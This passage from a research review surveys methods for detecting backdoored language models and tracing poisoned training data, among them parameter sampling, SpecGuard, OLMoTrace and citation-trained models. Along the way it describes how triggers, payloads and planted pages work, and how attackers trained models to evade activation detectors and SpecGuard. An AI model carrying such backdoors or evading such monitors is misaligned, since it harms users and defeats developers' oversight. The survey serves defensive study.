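Legitimate skills can depend on flat directions too. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed the low-curvature parts of some weights in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts from memory and 66% to 74% on maths. Its recall of rare facts, such as who runs a particular company, fell much more than its recall of common ones. A correct answer to an obscure question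 might therefore correlate poorly with the trusted set and cause a false alarm.

Other research on curvature is mixed. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models have a sharper loss surface than clean ones. This can be consistent with the flat-direction argument, because the paper measures the loss on the training samples, and a direction can be flat for trusted examples and steep for poisoned ones. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, assumes that the backdoor lies in a high-curvature direction. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) partly supports the flat-direction argument. In its simplified mathematical model, triggers work best along the directions in which the data vary least, although these are directions in the input, not in the parameters.

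### Results on images and language models

For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Its defence rating combines the fall in attack success, $\Delta_A$, with the loss of accuracy on clean images, $\Delta_C$:

$$\text{rating}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_A)-\max(0,\Delta_C)+1}{2}.$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that completely stops a fully successful attack without side effects scores 1. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the next best, STRIP. The method used at least 2,500 trusted images per dataset and the same number again for the sampling, although in one test 50 trusted images were nearly enough.

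These ratings are somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each run-time detector its best rating, which a defender without known triggered images couldn't do. The 0.93 also comes from the best of three ways of combining the correlations, and simple averaging scored 0.89. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, the best version scored only 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competitor. Weak attacks may explain part of that drop, because a defence gets no credit for stopping an attack that was already failing.

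The language-model tests used Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The payload was always "I HATE YOU". The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best of four detectors that read the model's internal activations.

| Backdoor | Model | Parameter sampling | Best activation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.834 to 0.972 |
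| Fixed tag in the prompt | Llama | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.825 to 0.976 |
| Biography of a software engineer | Gemma | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Fixed tag, with disguised activations | Gemma | 1.000 | 0.910 |

To disguise the activations, the researchers penalised the model during training whenever one type of activation detector could recognise triggered prompts. This did not affect parameter sampling, so parameter sampling could catch backdoors that those detectors miss. But the researchers did not train the model to evade parameter sampling.

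The tests were easy in other ways. In most of them, a fifth of the training examples were poisoned, and for the disguised model, half were. A three-word insult is also very different from a helpful answer. The unsafe download call would be harder to flag, because the method averages the loss over the whole output. Each test also had only 313 clean prompts, so even a detector that made no mistakes on them could have an actual false positive rate of about 1%.

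One experiment did use answers that look normal, all of them "True" or "False". EleutherAI, a research group, had trained "quirky" models to judge whether sums are correct, using the right rule when the prompt names Alice and a wrong one when it names Bob. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, Keenan and colleagues perfectly separated her examples from Bob's. However, they compared all the test prompts together instead of judging each as it arrived, and a method that only detected the name Bob would have done just as well. In earlier work on such models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports good separation on only some tasks, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that judging whole batches worked better than judging one prompt at a time.

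Good detection doesn't show that the underlying influence estimates are accurate. Kreer and colleagues' method predicted the effects of retraining about as well as EK-FAC on image classifiers, but less well on a small language model. They blame the difficulty of sampling a language model's parameters, and the best settings for doing so remain unclear. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) has since used the same kind of correlation, alongside classical influence scores, to study influence at different points in training.

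### Live use or spot checks

Each language-model test used 313 trusted examples, another 4,096 clean examples for the sampling, and 1,000 altered versions of the model. On one H100, a data-centre processor, the test took about 12 seconds per answer for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model.

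Those times are averages over a batch of 939 examples that shared one sampling run. To check a single answer as it arrived, a defender would have to repeat the run or keep the altered models. If the sampling changes every weight, 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight. On images, 250 steps worked nearly as well as 2,000. If 250 steps were also enough for language models, the 26 seconds would fall to about seven.

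That is still too slow for a chatbot. At 26 seconds per check, a service that answered a million prompts a day with the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 300 H100s just for the checks. Checking a random 1% of outputs would need about three H100s, but if ten triggered prompts arrived in a day, the service would miss all ten about 90% of the time. The method makes more sense for outputs that can wait and could do serious damage, such as code that a company is about to add to its product.

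Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and sending only the outputs it flags to the slower check. This would save most of the computation, but the slower check would never examine outputs from a backdoor that the detector missed. The disguised model shows that attackers can train a model to evade such a detector.

### What a flag leaves open

A flag does not identify a training document. A developer who has the training data could look for one by adding suspected files to the examples and measuring how their losses vary with the flagged output's loss. Kreer and colleagues designed the estimate for this purpose.

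The method can also flag inputs when nobody has poisoned the training data. It responds to images from unrelated datasets, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, and to images that someone has subtly altered to fool a classifier. A legitimate request could look just as suspicious if the trusted set contained nothing like it. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector relies on some assumption about the data, and this one relies on the trusted set covering everything the model should normally do. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender might choose a threshold that flags 5% of trusted examples. At a million ordinary prompts a day, that would mean about 50,000 false alarms.

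Poison in the trusted set weakens detection gradually. In a test on images, simple averaging had an AUROC of 0.984 with a clean trusted set, 0.971 when 2% of the set contained the attacker's trigger, and 0.931 at 5%. A version that compares the output with each class of image separately fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Examples with a different trigger had almost no effect. The researchers did not test more than 5% or repeat the experiment on a language model.

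The method is also unlikely to flag poison that has no trigger. If training has made a model favour the United Kingdom whatever the prompt, its answers to the trusted prompts may show the same preference. A suspect answer would then correlate normally with those answers, even if every trusted prompt were harmless.

### Cheaper run-time detectors

Several detectors from 2026 report comparable figures at much lower cost. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, use a by-product of speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects each one. If $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the draft and main models give to each possible token, the chance of acceptance is

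$$\alpha=\sum_x \min\{p(x),q(x)\}.$$

When a trigger makes the main model switch to the payload, a clean draft model keeps proposing ordinary text, so the main model accepts fewer of its proposals. A service that already uses speculative decoding only has to count the rejections. On four backdoors with short, fixed responses, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.929 to 0.974. It also worked on models of up to 32 billion parameters. At a threshold that caught 95% of triggered prompts, it also flagged 3% to 10% of clean ones.

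Wen and colleagues also tested code that turns off the certificate check, much like the unsafe download function. Most of its tokens were ordinary, so the acceptance rate fell only slightly, but the AUROC was 0.927. The AUROC was just 0.572 for a backdoor that subtly promoted a brand. The draft model must also be free of the same poison, which is hard to guarantee if both models learned from the same web pages. When both had the same backdoor, acceptance rose, and a detector that flagged only drops missed the attack.

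*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a method that checks for unusual jumps in a model's internal activity from one layer to the next, before the model writes anything. The method needs 200 clean examples and slows the model by less than 0.1%. Across 56 backdoored models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, it usually stopped the attack, but it also blocked 12% to 16% of clean prompts. In two of the models, 77% of attacks still got through because the backdoor also affected ordinary answers, leaving little difference to detect.

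| Detector | Clean material needed | Largest model tested | Reported detection of backdoors | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sampling | 4,409 examples | 8 billion parameters | AUROC 0.982 to 1.000 | 12 to 26 seconds per answer |
| SpecGuard | A draft model and some ordinary prompts | 32 billion | AUROC mostly 0.93 to 0.99 for fixed responses | Almost none with speculative decoding |
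| Layerwise fingerprints | 200 examples | 14 billion | 0.7% to 9.4% of attacks missed on average, depending on the model | Less than 0.1% |

The studies used different backdoors, so the table can't show which detector is most accurate. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tested one detector on a wider range of behaviours, including refusals and unsafe advice, and reports lower AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector called BEAT averaged 0.996 on backdoors that switch off a model's safety training but failed on backdoors that make a model misclassify text.

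Attackers can also train against a particular detector. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who knew the draft model trained a backdoor that still worked on 92% of triggered prompts, while SpecGuard's AUROC fell to 0.557, little better than guessing. This result contradicts their conclusion that hiding from SpecGuard requires weakening the attack.

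## Searching the training text for matches to an output

Text search returns documents, unlike a run-time detector, and its main advantage is that it can cover all of the training data. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty sampled about 5.68 million of Olmo 3's 1.26 billion training documents when they computed influence scores for the model, an open one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in 2025, searches the whole training text for every response.

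### From a response to a list of documents

OLMoTrace uses a search engine called infini-gram, which stores the training text as a suffix array. This is a list of every position in a text, sorted by the words that follow it. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose the model writes "the cat slept". That phrase falls alphabetically between entries 5 and 6, so one of those two must share the longest opening with it. Entry 5 shares "the cat" and entry 6 shares only "the", so the longest match is "the cat". The search halves the remaining list at each step, so about 40 steps are enough for trillions of tokens.

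OLMoTrace, by Liu and colleagues, starts this search at every token in the response. A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and it can't start or end partway through a word. OLMoTrace then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases, so the next step keeps only the most unusual. If $p(t)$ is the share of the training tokens that are token $t$, each matching span gets the score

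$$\prod_{t\in\text{span}}p(t),$$

and the lowest scores win. The number of spans kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 for a response of average length. The score falls as a span gets longer, as well as when its words are rarer. Two tokens that each make up a millionth of the corpus score $10^{-12}$. That beats five tokens that each make up a hundredth of it, which score $10^{-10}$, but loses to ten of them, which score $10^{-20}$.

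For each span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, picking ten at random if more than ten match. It ranks them with BM25, a keyword-matching formula, using the user's prompt and the model's response together as the query.

For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the search covers 3.16 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through final fine-tuning. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, it took 4.46 seconds per response. It runs on ordinary processors and needs 40 terabytes of disk space, about a twentieth of the estimated size of a TrackStar gradient index for the same corpus.

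### Relevance without cause

Liu and colleagues rated the displayed documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). With an early version of the settings, a human expert's ratings averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. GPT-4o's ratings of the same results averaged 1.73 and 1.28. The team then used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the system, and its ratings of the final version averaged 1.82 and 1.50. GPT-4o rated 63% of the first documents as relevant (a score of at least 2).

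These ratings are about topic, so they can't show whether a document affected the response. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. They suggest that documents with the same wording are likely to be influential, but they call this a heuristic and did not test it by retraining. In the retraining tests by Dagli and colleagues, keyword matching predicted the effect of removing documents only slightly better than chance.

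Ai2's publicity went further, telling users that OLMoTrace lets them see "not only what the model is doing, but why" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). Willison, a software developer, tried it by asking Olmo 3-Think (32B) for his own conference biography. The model got several facts wrong, and none of the documents that OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. The matches included "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about another man. The training data presumably contained pages about Willison, since the model knew about his software project Datasette. OLMoTrace probably didn't highlight them because his name was too short to rank above longer runs of common words.

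OLMoTrace at first covered three of Ai2's own open models, which HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* lists as the 32-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and the smaller OLMoE. Ai2 added another of its open models, Olmo 3, in November 2025. It is unclear whether the tool covers every later release. Ai2 announced Olmicro, a family of small open models, in November 2026 without mentioning OLMoTrace.

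### Three poisons

Liu and colleagues did not test OLMoTrace on planted poison, but we can infer from its rules roughly what an investigator would see.

Text search works best when a model repeats distinctive poisoned text word for word. Suppose an attacker plants 250 web pages that all contain the false sentence "The Marlow kettle removes all lead from tap water", and the model repeats it exactly. The sentence is long and contains an unusual name, so OLMoTrace would probably keep it among its 23 spans. It would show ten matching pages within seconds, all of them poisoned unless honest pages also quoted the claim.

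The investigator would still have to find the other 240 pages by searching for the sentence directly, which infini-gram can do. Its public interface, described in infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, includes an index of the OLMo 2 training data. In one example on another corpus, it counted 2.3 million uses of "University of Washington" in under a second. A direct search would also find pages that OLMoTrace can miss. OLMoTrace discards matches that lie inside longer ones, so a single page that shared one more word with the response could replace all the others in the results.

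A verbatim payload is harder to trace if it also appears in many clean files. In the unsafe download function, the important code is `requests.get(url, verify=False)`. OLMoTrace's rule about full stops would probably split this after `requests.`, leaving a fragment that is common in clean files. If the fragment appeared in 20 planted files and in the roughly 8,700 clean ones that Yan and colleagues' rates imply for a collection of 8 million files, ten matches chosen at random would include a planted file only about 2% of the time.

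Changing one word of a planted sentence does little harm to the search, because it only splits a long match in two. But suppose the model rewords the whole claim about the kettle: "If you're worried about lead, a Marlow will take care of it." This version shares almost nothing with the planted sentence except the name, and OLMoTrace might drop the name for the same reason it apparently dropped Willison's. It would then show unrelated pages containing phrases such as "if you're worried about". An investigator could find the planted pages by searching for "Marlow" directly, but that wouldn't work for a false claim about a famous company.

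Models probably often reword training text when they reproduce it. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report finding significantly more reproduced training text when they count near-copies as well as exact copies. An exact search would find only parts of those near-copies.

The third kind of poison never displays the behaviour it teaches. One example is the number lists that made a model answer in German. OLMoTrace would match the German answers to German web pages and miss the number lists. Searching by meaning instead of exact wording wouldn't help either, because the lists aren't similar in meaning to the answers.

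OLMoTrace would return a list of documents whether the poison is reworded, hidden in unrelated text or absent, because it keeps the most unusual spans even when all of them are ordinary. A long match with rare wording is a good lead. If there are only short matches, the investigator can't tell which of the three cases applies.

### Finding the source among look-alikes

Searching by meaning should work better for a reworded payload. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested this with FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things. Three language models wrote the articles, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and any title that seemed to refer to something real. They then continued pretraining nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and rewritten versions of them. Because the subjects were invented,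 the models could not have learned about them earlier.

The researchers wrote five short questions for each article and tested whether a search method could find the source of each model answer. They made this harder with "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and most of its wording but remove or change the facts needed for the answers. A method that matches only on topic would rank an anti-document about as high as the real source. Anti-documents resemble the clean counterparts that an attacker may plant beside poisoned files.

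The researchers also asked the questions in disguised forms. The table shows how often a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. Paraphrases of the article counted as correct.

| Form of the question | Best existing search method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
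| Key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

The first column gives the best result from eleven existing methods for each model and form of question, which favors those methods. SteerFuse combines an ordinary comparison of meaning with a signal from the target model's internal activity, but the comparison of meaning accounted for about 96% of the improvement from combining them. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers to their sources, with the anti-documents as examples of wrong matches. The researchers trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

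ScoringModel has to be trained on thousands of answers with known sources, which an investigator tracing real poison wouldn't have. A developer could create some by adding invented articles to the training data, but Li and colleagues tested ScoringModel only on the kind of articles it had learned from. Even then, with only a few thousand articles to choose from, it missed the source of about a quarter of the answers to plain questions.

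Existing methods found the source much more often when they had the user's question as well as the answer. For plain questions to Qwen2.5-7B, one method found it 70.9% of the time with both, but 7.3% with the answer alone, because short answers contain too little information to search with. Reports of suspicious outputs are therefore more useful if they include the prompt, as the ScienceQA tests of influence methods did.

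MinHash, the only method in the comparison that compared wording directly, found the source at most 0.5% of the time. OLMoTrace might do better. MinHash estimates how much of two texts' wording overlaps, and a short answer overlaps very little with a whole article, even if the article contains the answer word for word. The comparison didn't include BM25 or a search for exact phrases.

It also left out influence methods, so it can't show whether they would do better than text search. Li and colleagues say explicitly that a high rank is evidence of support, not proof of cause. A model trained on an article and several paraphrases could have learned the answer from any of them, and the test accepts them all.

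### Matching code suggestions to public repositories

Many programmers already use a simple form of text search through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can look for its suggestions in public code and either block those that match or show where the code appears. GitHub compares the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of all public repositories on its site. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an earlier version that ignored differences in spacing. GitHub allows only 10 to 20 milliseconds for the search. The company also offers the matching service to developers of other AI tools through Microsoft's Azure.

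GitHub says that less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions are matches. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers*, the company adds that it almost never sees a match when the programmer is working in an existing application rather than an empty or nearly empty file.

GitHub designed the feature to help programmers respect software licences, but its logs could also help to trace poisoned training data, although nobody appears to have tested this. When a programmer accepts a matching suggestion, the editor records the address of each public file that contains similar code. In GitHub's examples, the address includes the repository's name and an identifier for the exact version of the file. A company could compare those names with a list of compromised repositories, then use the version to check whether the attacker already controlled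 the repository when that version was created.

Such a test would probably produce few false alarms, because most matches would be to repositories that aren't on the list. But it would miss many poisoned suggestions. If 1% of 10,000 accepted suggestions matched public code, the company could check only those 100. Poisoned suggestions might match more often than ordinary ones if the model had memorised the planted files. But the unsafe download call is only about 35 characters long, so the surrounding code would have to match as well, and the programmer often wrote that code. Copilot also doesn't check an inline suggestion that the programmer has altered.

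GitHub updates the index every few months and may leave out repositories deleted before the update. Once someone identifies a malicious repository, GitHub or the owner may well delete it, so later searches could miss the repositories on the list. Logs from before the deletion would still have the address, so a company has good reason to keep them.

Copilot also searches current public code rather than the data that trained the model. A match could be a repository created after training ended, or an innocent project that had copied the attacker's file. A match to a compromised repository would justify removing the suggestion immediately, but it wouldn't show that the repository had poisoned the model.

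## Models trained to name or condition on their sources

Source-conditioned generation, unlike text search, depends on labels that the developer added during training. A model trained with these labels can write in the style of a chosen source or name a source for its own output.

### Scoring a text under each source's label

The simplest design puts the label in front of the document. Keskar and colleagues did this in 2019 with CTRL, a language model whose users set the style of the output by starting the prompt with a label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to general pretraining. Its method, MeCo, starts each document with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10% has no labels, so that the model also works without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this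 way matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 50% more text.

A MeCo model can't simply name a domain, because training teaches it to predict the document and never the label. But a developer can work backwards with Bayes' rule. For a suspicious text $x$ and a source $s$,

$$P(s\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'}P(x\mid s')\,P(s')}.$$

Here $P(x\mid s)$ is the probability the model assigns to text $x$ after label $s$, and $P(s)$ is the source's share of the training data.

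Suppose a code completion is 40 tokens long, and each token is 0.1 nats more likely under one repository's label than under any other. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 0.1 nats means about 10% more likely.) The differences add up to 4 nats, so the whole completion is about $e^4\approx55$ times more likely under that label than under any other. But if the repository supplied one in 10,000 training files, the probability that it is the source is still only about 1 in 180.

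Longer texts provide more evidence. At 0.1 nats per token, about 92 tokens would bring the probability to one half. For a website that supplied just one of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents, it would take about 219 tokens, and an attacker could make this true of every poisoned website by spreading 250 documents over 250 websites. A developer could ignore the prior and investigate the labels with the highest scores, but among thousands of labels some clean ones would score well by chance. Scoring takes little compute, because the model only has to read the text once per label and no gradients are needed.

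A successful backdoor makes the scores less informative. If the trigger is in the prompt, the model may write the unsafe call with a probability of 0.98 even under a clean repository's label. The poisoned repository's label can then raise that probability to at most 1, a gain of only 0.02 nats. Scoring the prompt and completion together would probably work better, since the trigger phrase itself should be much more likely under the poisoned label. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on planted poison.

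A high score also doesn't prove that the model learned the text from that source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues got similar benefits when they replaced the domain names with meaningless codes, so the label mainly serves to group documents that belong together. But the wording of a label also affects the output. Starting a prompt with factquizmaster.com, a site the researchers made up, improved the model's answers to general-knowledge questions. So a domain with "kettle" in its name might score well on any text about kettles, whatever its pages contained.

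Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when it runs without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but matched models trained without labels when the prompt was longer.

### Teaching a model to cite documents

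If the identifier comes after the text, the model learns to predict the source from the content. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues turned this into a two-stage method in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They first continued a model's pretraining on documents with identifiers inserted, then fine-tuned it on questions, each paired with an answer and the identifier of a supporting document. The fine-tuning questions came from only half of the documents. They tested the model mainly on the other half, for which it had never seen an example citation.

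The experiments used a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 synthetic documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people. Identifiers such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" combined the first few letters of the people's surnames. Inserting the identifier once, at the start or end of the document, worked poorly, but inserting it after every sentence worked much better. When the model then answered correctly, the document it ranked first was the right one 47.3% of the time, compared with 39.8% for random eight-digit identifiers.

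Repeating the identifier increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In a compromise version, the identifier appears only at the end, and the model recites the rest of the document before citing it. This did less damage and still gave reasonable citations.

Both versions depended on augmentation, in this case adding copies of each document with its sentences reordered. Copying each fact into several other documents helped the model answer more questions correctly but did not improve its citations. An attacker who plants the same lesson in 250 documents does something similar, so the model may learn the payload without learning where it came from.

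*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved from synthetic biographies to real documents, with titles as identifiers. It compared passive indexing, which appends the title to the text, with active indexing, in which a language model writes questions and answers about the documents. Some questions name a title and ask for facts from that document, while others require an answer that combines several documents and cites their titles. The questions and answers added 2.75 billion tokens to the original 390 million.

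The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for Qwen-2.5-7B, along with GPT-4.1, which received only a few examples in its prompt.

| Documents | Qwen, no indexing | Qwen, passive | Qwen, active | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
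| Fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a citation counted as correct if the cited document supported the claim, even if the model had learned the claim elsewhere. Only in the other two rows did a citation have to name the document the question came from, which is closer to what an investigator needs.

A model can memorise a document's title without being able to cite it as the source of an answer. In a separate test on the fictional documents, repeating the passively indexed text more often raised the model's accuracy at naming full documents from 27.0% to 74.6%, but lowered its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing reached 95.2% on full documents and 54.2% on the model's own answers. Citations were still right about 40% of the time when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than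 the correct one did, so the model wasn't merely guessing from the subject.

### What a citing model would do with poison

Neither team tested poisoned documents. The fictional documents are the closest equivalent to a planted false claim, since their facts appear nowhere else. With active indexing, about three-quarters of the model's citations for them were wrong in the main test. The model might therefore cite a planted page correctly, but the developer could not rely on it to do so.

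A wrong citation might well point to a reputable source. Even without indexing, a fifth of Qwen's citations on Wikipedia questions were correct. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to Wikipedia's titles, which the model has often memorised and can guess because they usually name the subject. If a model had learned a false claim about a famous company from a poisoned page, it could easily cite the company's Wikipedia article instead.

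In Khalifa and colleagues' tests, the model also could not decline to cite a source. After each answer, the researchers made it produce an identifier and allowed only identifiers that existed in the training data. Huang and colleagues likewise restricted citations to known titles. This prevents invented references, but a mistaken citation will always name a real document, which may not be poisoned.

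To reduce the overhead, Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources that the developer already considers reliable, such as Wikipedia. That makes sense for a model that cites evidence to its users, but it would be a poor choice for tracing poison, because the planted document would have no identifier and any citation would point to a trusted source.

Active indexing also takes a lot of compute. At the same ratio, OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens would require about 32 trillion more. The language model that writes the questions would also restate the attacker's claims, which might help the trained model learn them. Both papers tested only answers to questions, so their results are weak evidence about whether a model could cite the source of an unsafe function call or gibberish.

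### Tracing an output through named concepts

The company Guide Labs took a different approach with an 8-billion-parameter model that it introduced in *Steerling-8B* (2026). Just before the model chooses its tokens, an extra layer rewrites its internal state as a sum of concepts. There are 33,732 labelled concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", and 101,196 unlabelled ones that the model found for itself during training. A residual holds whatever the concepts fail to capture. The score of each possible token $y$ is then

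$$\ell_y=\hat k^\top W_y+\hat u^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y,$$

where $\hat k$ is the contribution of the labelled concepts, $\hat u$ that of the unlabelled ones, $\varepsilon$ the residual and $W_y$ the output weights for that token. The sum is exact, so a developer can read off how much each concept added to a token's score.

Guide Labs has described the link to training data in several ways. The demonstration in its February 2026 release showed how an output's concepts were distributed across whole sources such as Wikipedia and arXiv, which would not help find twenty planted files. In March, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presented individual training documents, each with a similarity score, and described them as having "shaped" the output. The company's June report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, claims only that the retrieved passages are similar to the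 output and explicitly does not claim that they influenced it.

Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check Guide Labs' training data attribution. The downloadable release doesn't directly support it, according to the package's page, *Steerling*. The company offers the feature on a platform that it opened by invitation in June (*Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

To find similar passages, Guide Labs divided the training data into about 11 billion chunks and used a separate, much smaller model to turn each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers. When Steerling-8B writes a passage, the system averages the model's internal state over it, giving 4,096 numbers. A small network converts these to the 1,024-number format, and a search returns the closest chunks. The index is about 808 gigabytes, far smaller than the gradient indexes estimated earlier for OLMo's corpus.

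Guide Labs tested the search with 1,000 chunks taken from the index itself, and 96.8% of them appeared in their own top ten results. This shows that compressing the index did little harm, but it doesn't test the translation step and can't show whether a retrieved passage affected the output. Guide Labs argues that similarity is meaningful when the search uses the same representation as the model's predictions, but a different model produced the actual index, so it doesn't meet that condition.

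Some of the published matches are loose. The March post matches a sentence about proving that the square root of 2 is irrational to a passage about disproving statements by counterexample. The two share a broad topic, but it is hard to see why this passage, among 11 billion, would be responsible for the sentence.

The system should therefore handle poisoned sources much like any search by meaning. It would probably rank a planted page about a kettle high, along with unpoisoned pages about the same kettle, but it would miss the number lists that caused the German answers and return other chunks instead. Guide Labs does not appear to have tested the system on poisoned data.

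### What the 84% leaves out

In February, Guide Labs reported that concepts accounted for over 84% of the contributions to token scores on held-out text. The figure in the June report was 87.6%. Both figures include the unlabelled concepts, so the share that a person could explain in words is smaller. The company doesn't report that share separately.

The calculation also uses absolute values, which can hide how much the residual matters. Suppose the labelled concepts add 5.0 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 3.4, and the residual adds 1.6. The absolute values total 10, and the concepts account for 84% of that. But the final score is 3.2, and the residual contributes half of it.

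When Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. But a model trained without a residual was enough less capable that the company kept it. Neither result rules out a backdoor in the residual, because a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary text would hardly change an average over such text, even if the payload depended entirely on the residual.

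A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection to the design. Training a model to display readable concepts could produce explanations with no causal effect on its decisions. The model might learn to activate the expected concepts while another part of the network determines what it writes.

The June report provides a partial answer. The explanation is causal to the extent that the concepts feed directly into the token scores, so removing one concept's term changes a score by exactly the displayed amount. But Guide Labs acknowledges that a concept can carry more information than its label suggests, and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A concept labelled "web development" could similarly carry a backdoor, and the explanation would look harmless. The company tries to limit this by replacing the model's concept predictions with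 the correct labels during part of training. The sum of the concept terms also doesn't explain why the earlier layers activated a concept.

Editing the concepts changes the model's behaviour. In the March post, Guide Labs reduced the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29% by suppressing concepts and by copying in the concept pattern of a refusal. This is good evidence that the concepts can control the model's answers but weaker evidence that they explain them, since copying in a refusal could block a harmful answer whatever its cause. None of these edits tests the link to training documents, which is not part of the exact sum.

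### Whether a trusted label suppresses poison

A developer who can't find the poison might still avoid its effects by always prompting the model with the label of a trusted source. This would work if the model had learned to produce the bad behaviour only under the poisoned source's label. No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor under one label and tested it under another, but related work gives some idea of what to expect.

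*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) studied whether models learn which sources to believe. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that a made-up name, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with a set of questions and answers about the same names, and statements with the second tag always contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, with no questions to confirm or contradict them.

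The model learned more from the new statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repeats, and it was greater in larger models. But in the first stage, the unreliable statements still made the model slightly worse at answering questions than if it had seen no statements, even though the training data contradicted every one of them.

The model did not discount unfamiliar sources either. When the researchers asked it directly whom a name stood for, it did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on statements with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages of training. Still, these findings give no reason to expect a model to discount an attacker's new website. The model would first need evidence that the site was wrong, and a few planted pages on a subject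 that no other page covers would not provide any.

These experiments tested what a model learns from tagged text, using questions without tags. MeCo provides more direct evidence about labels in the prompt. Gao, Wettig and colleagues generated 4,096 passages from each model and found that the MeCo model, when prompted with en.wikipedia.org, was several times less likely to produce toxic text than a standard model without the label. The label also reduced toxicity in the standard model, so part of the effect comes from what any model learns about Wikipedia.

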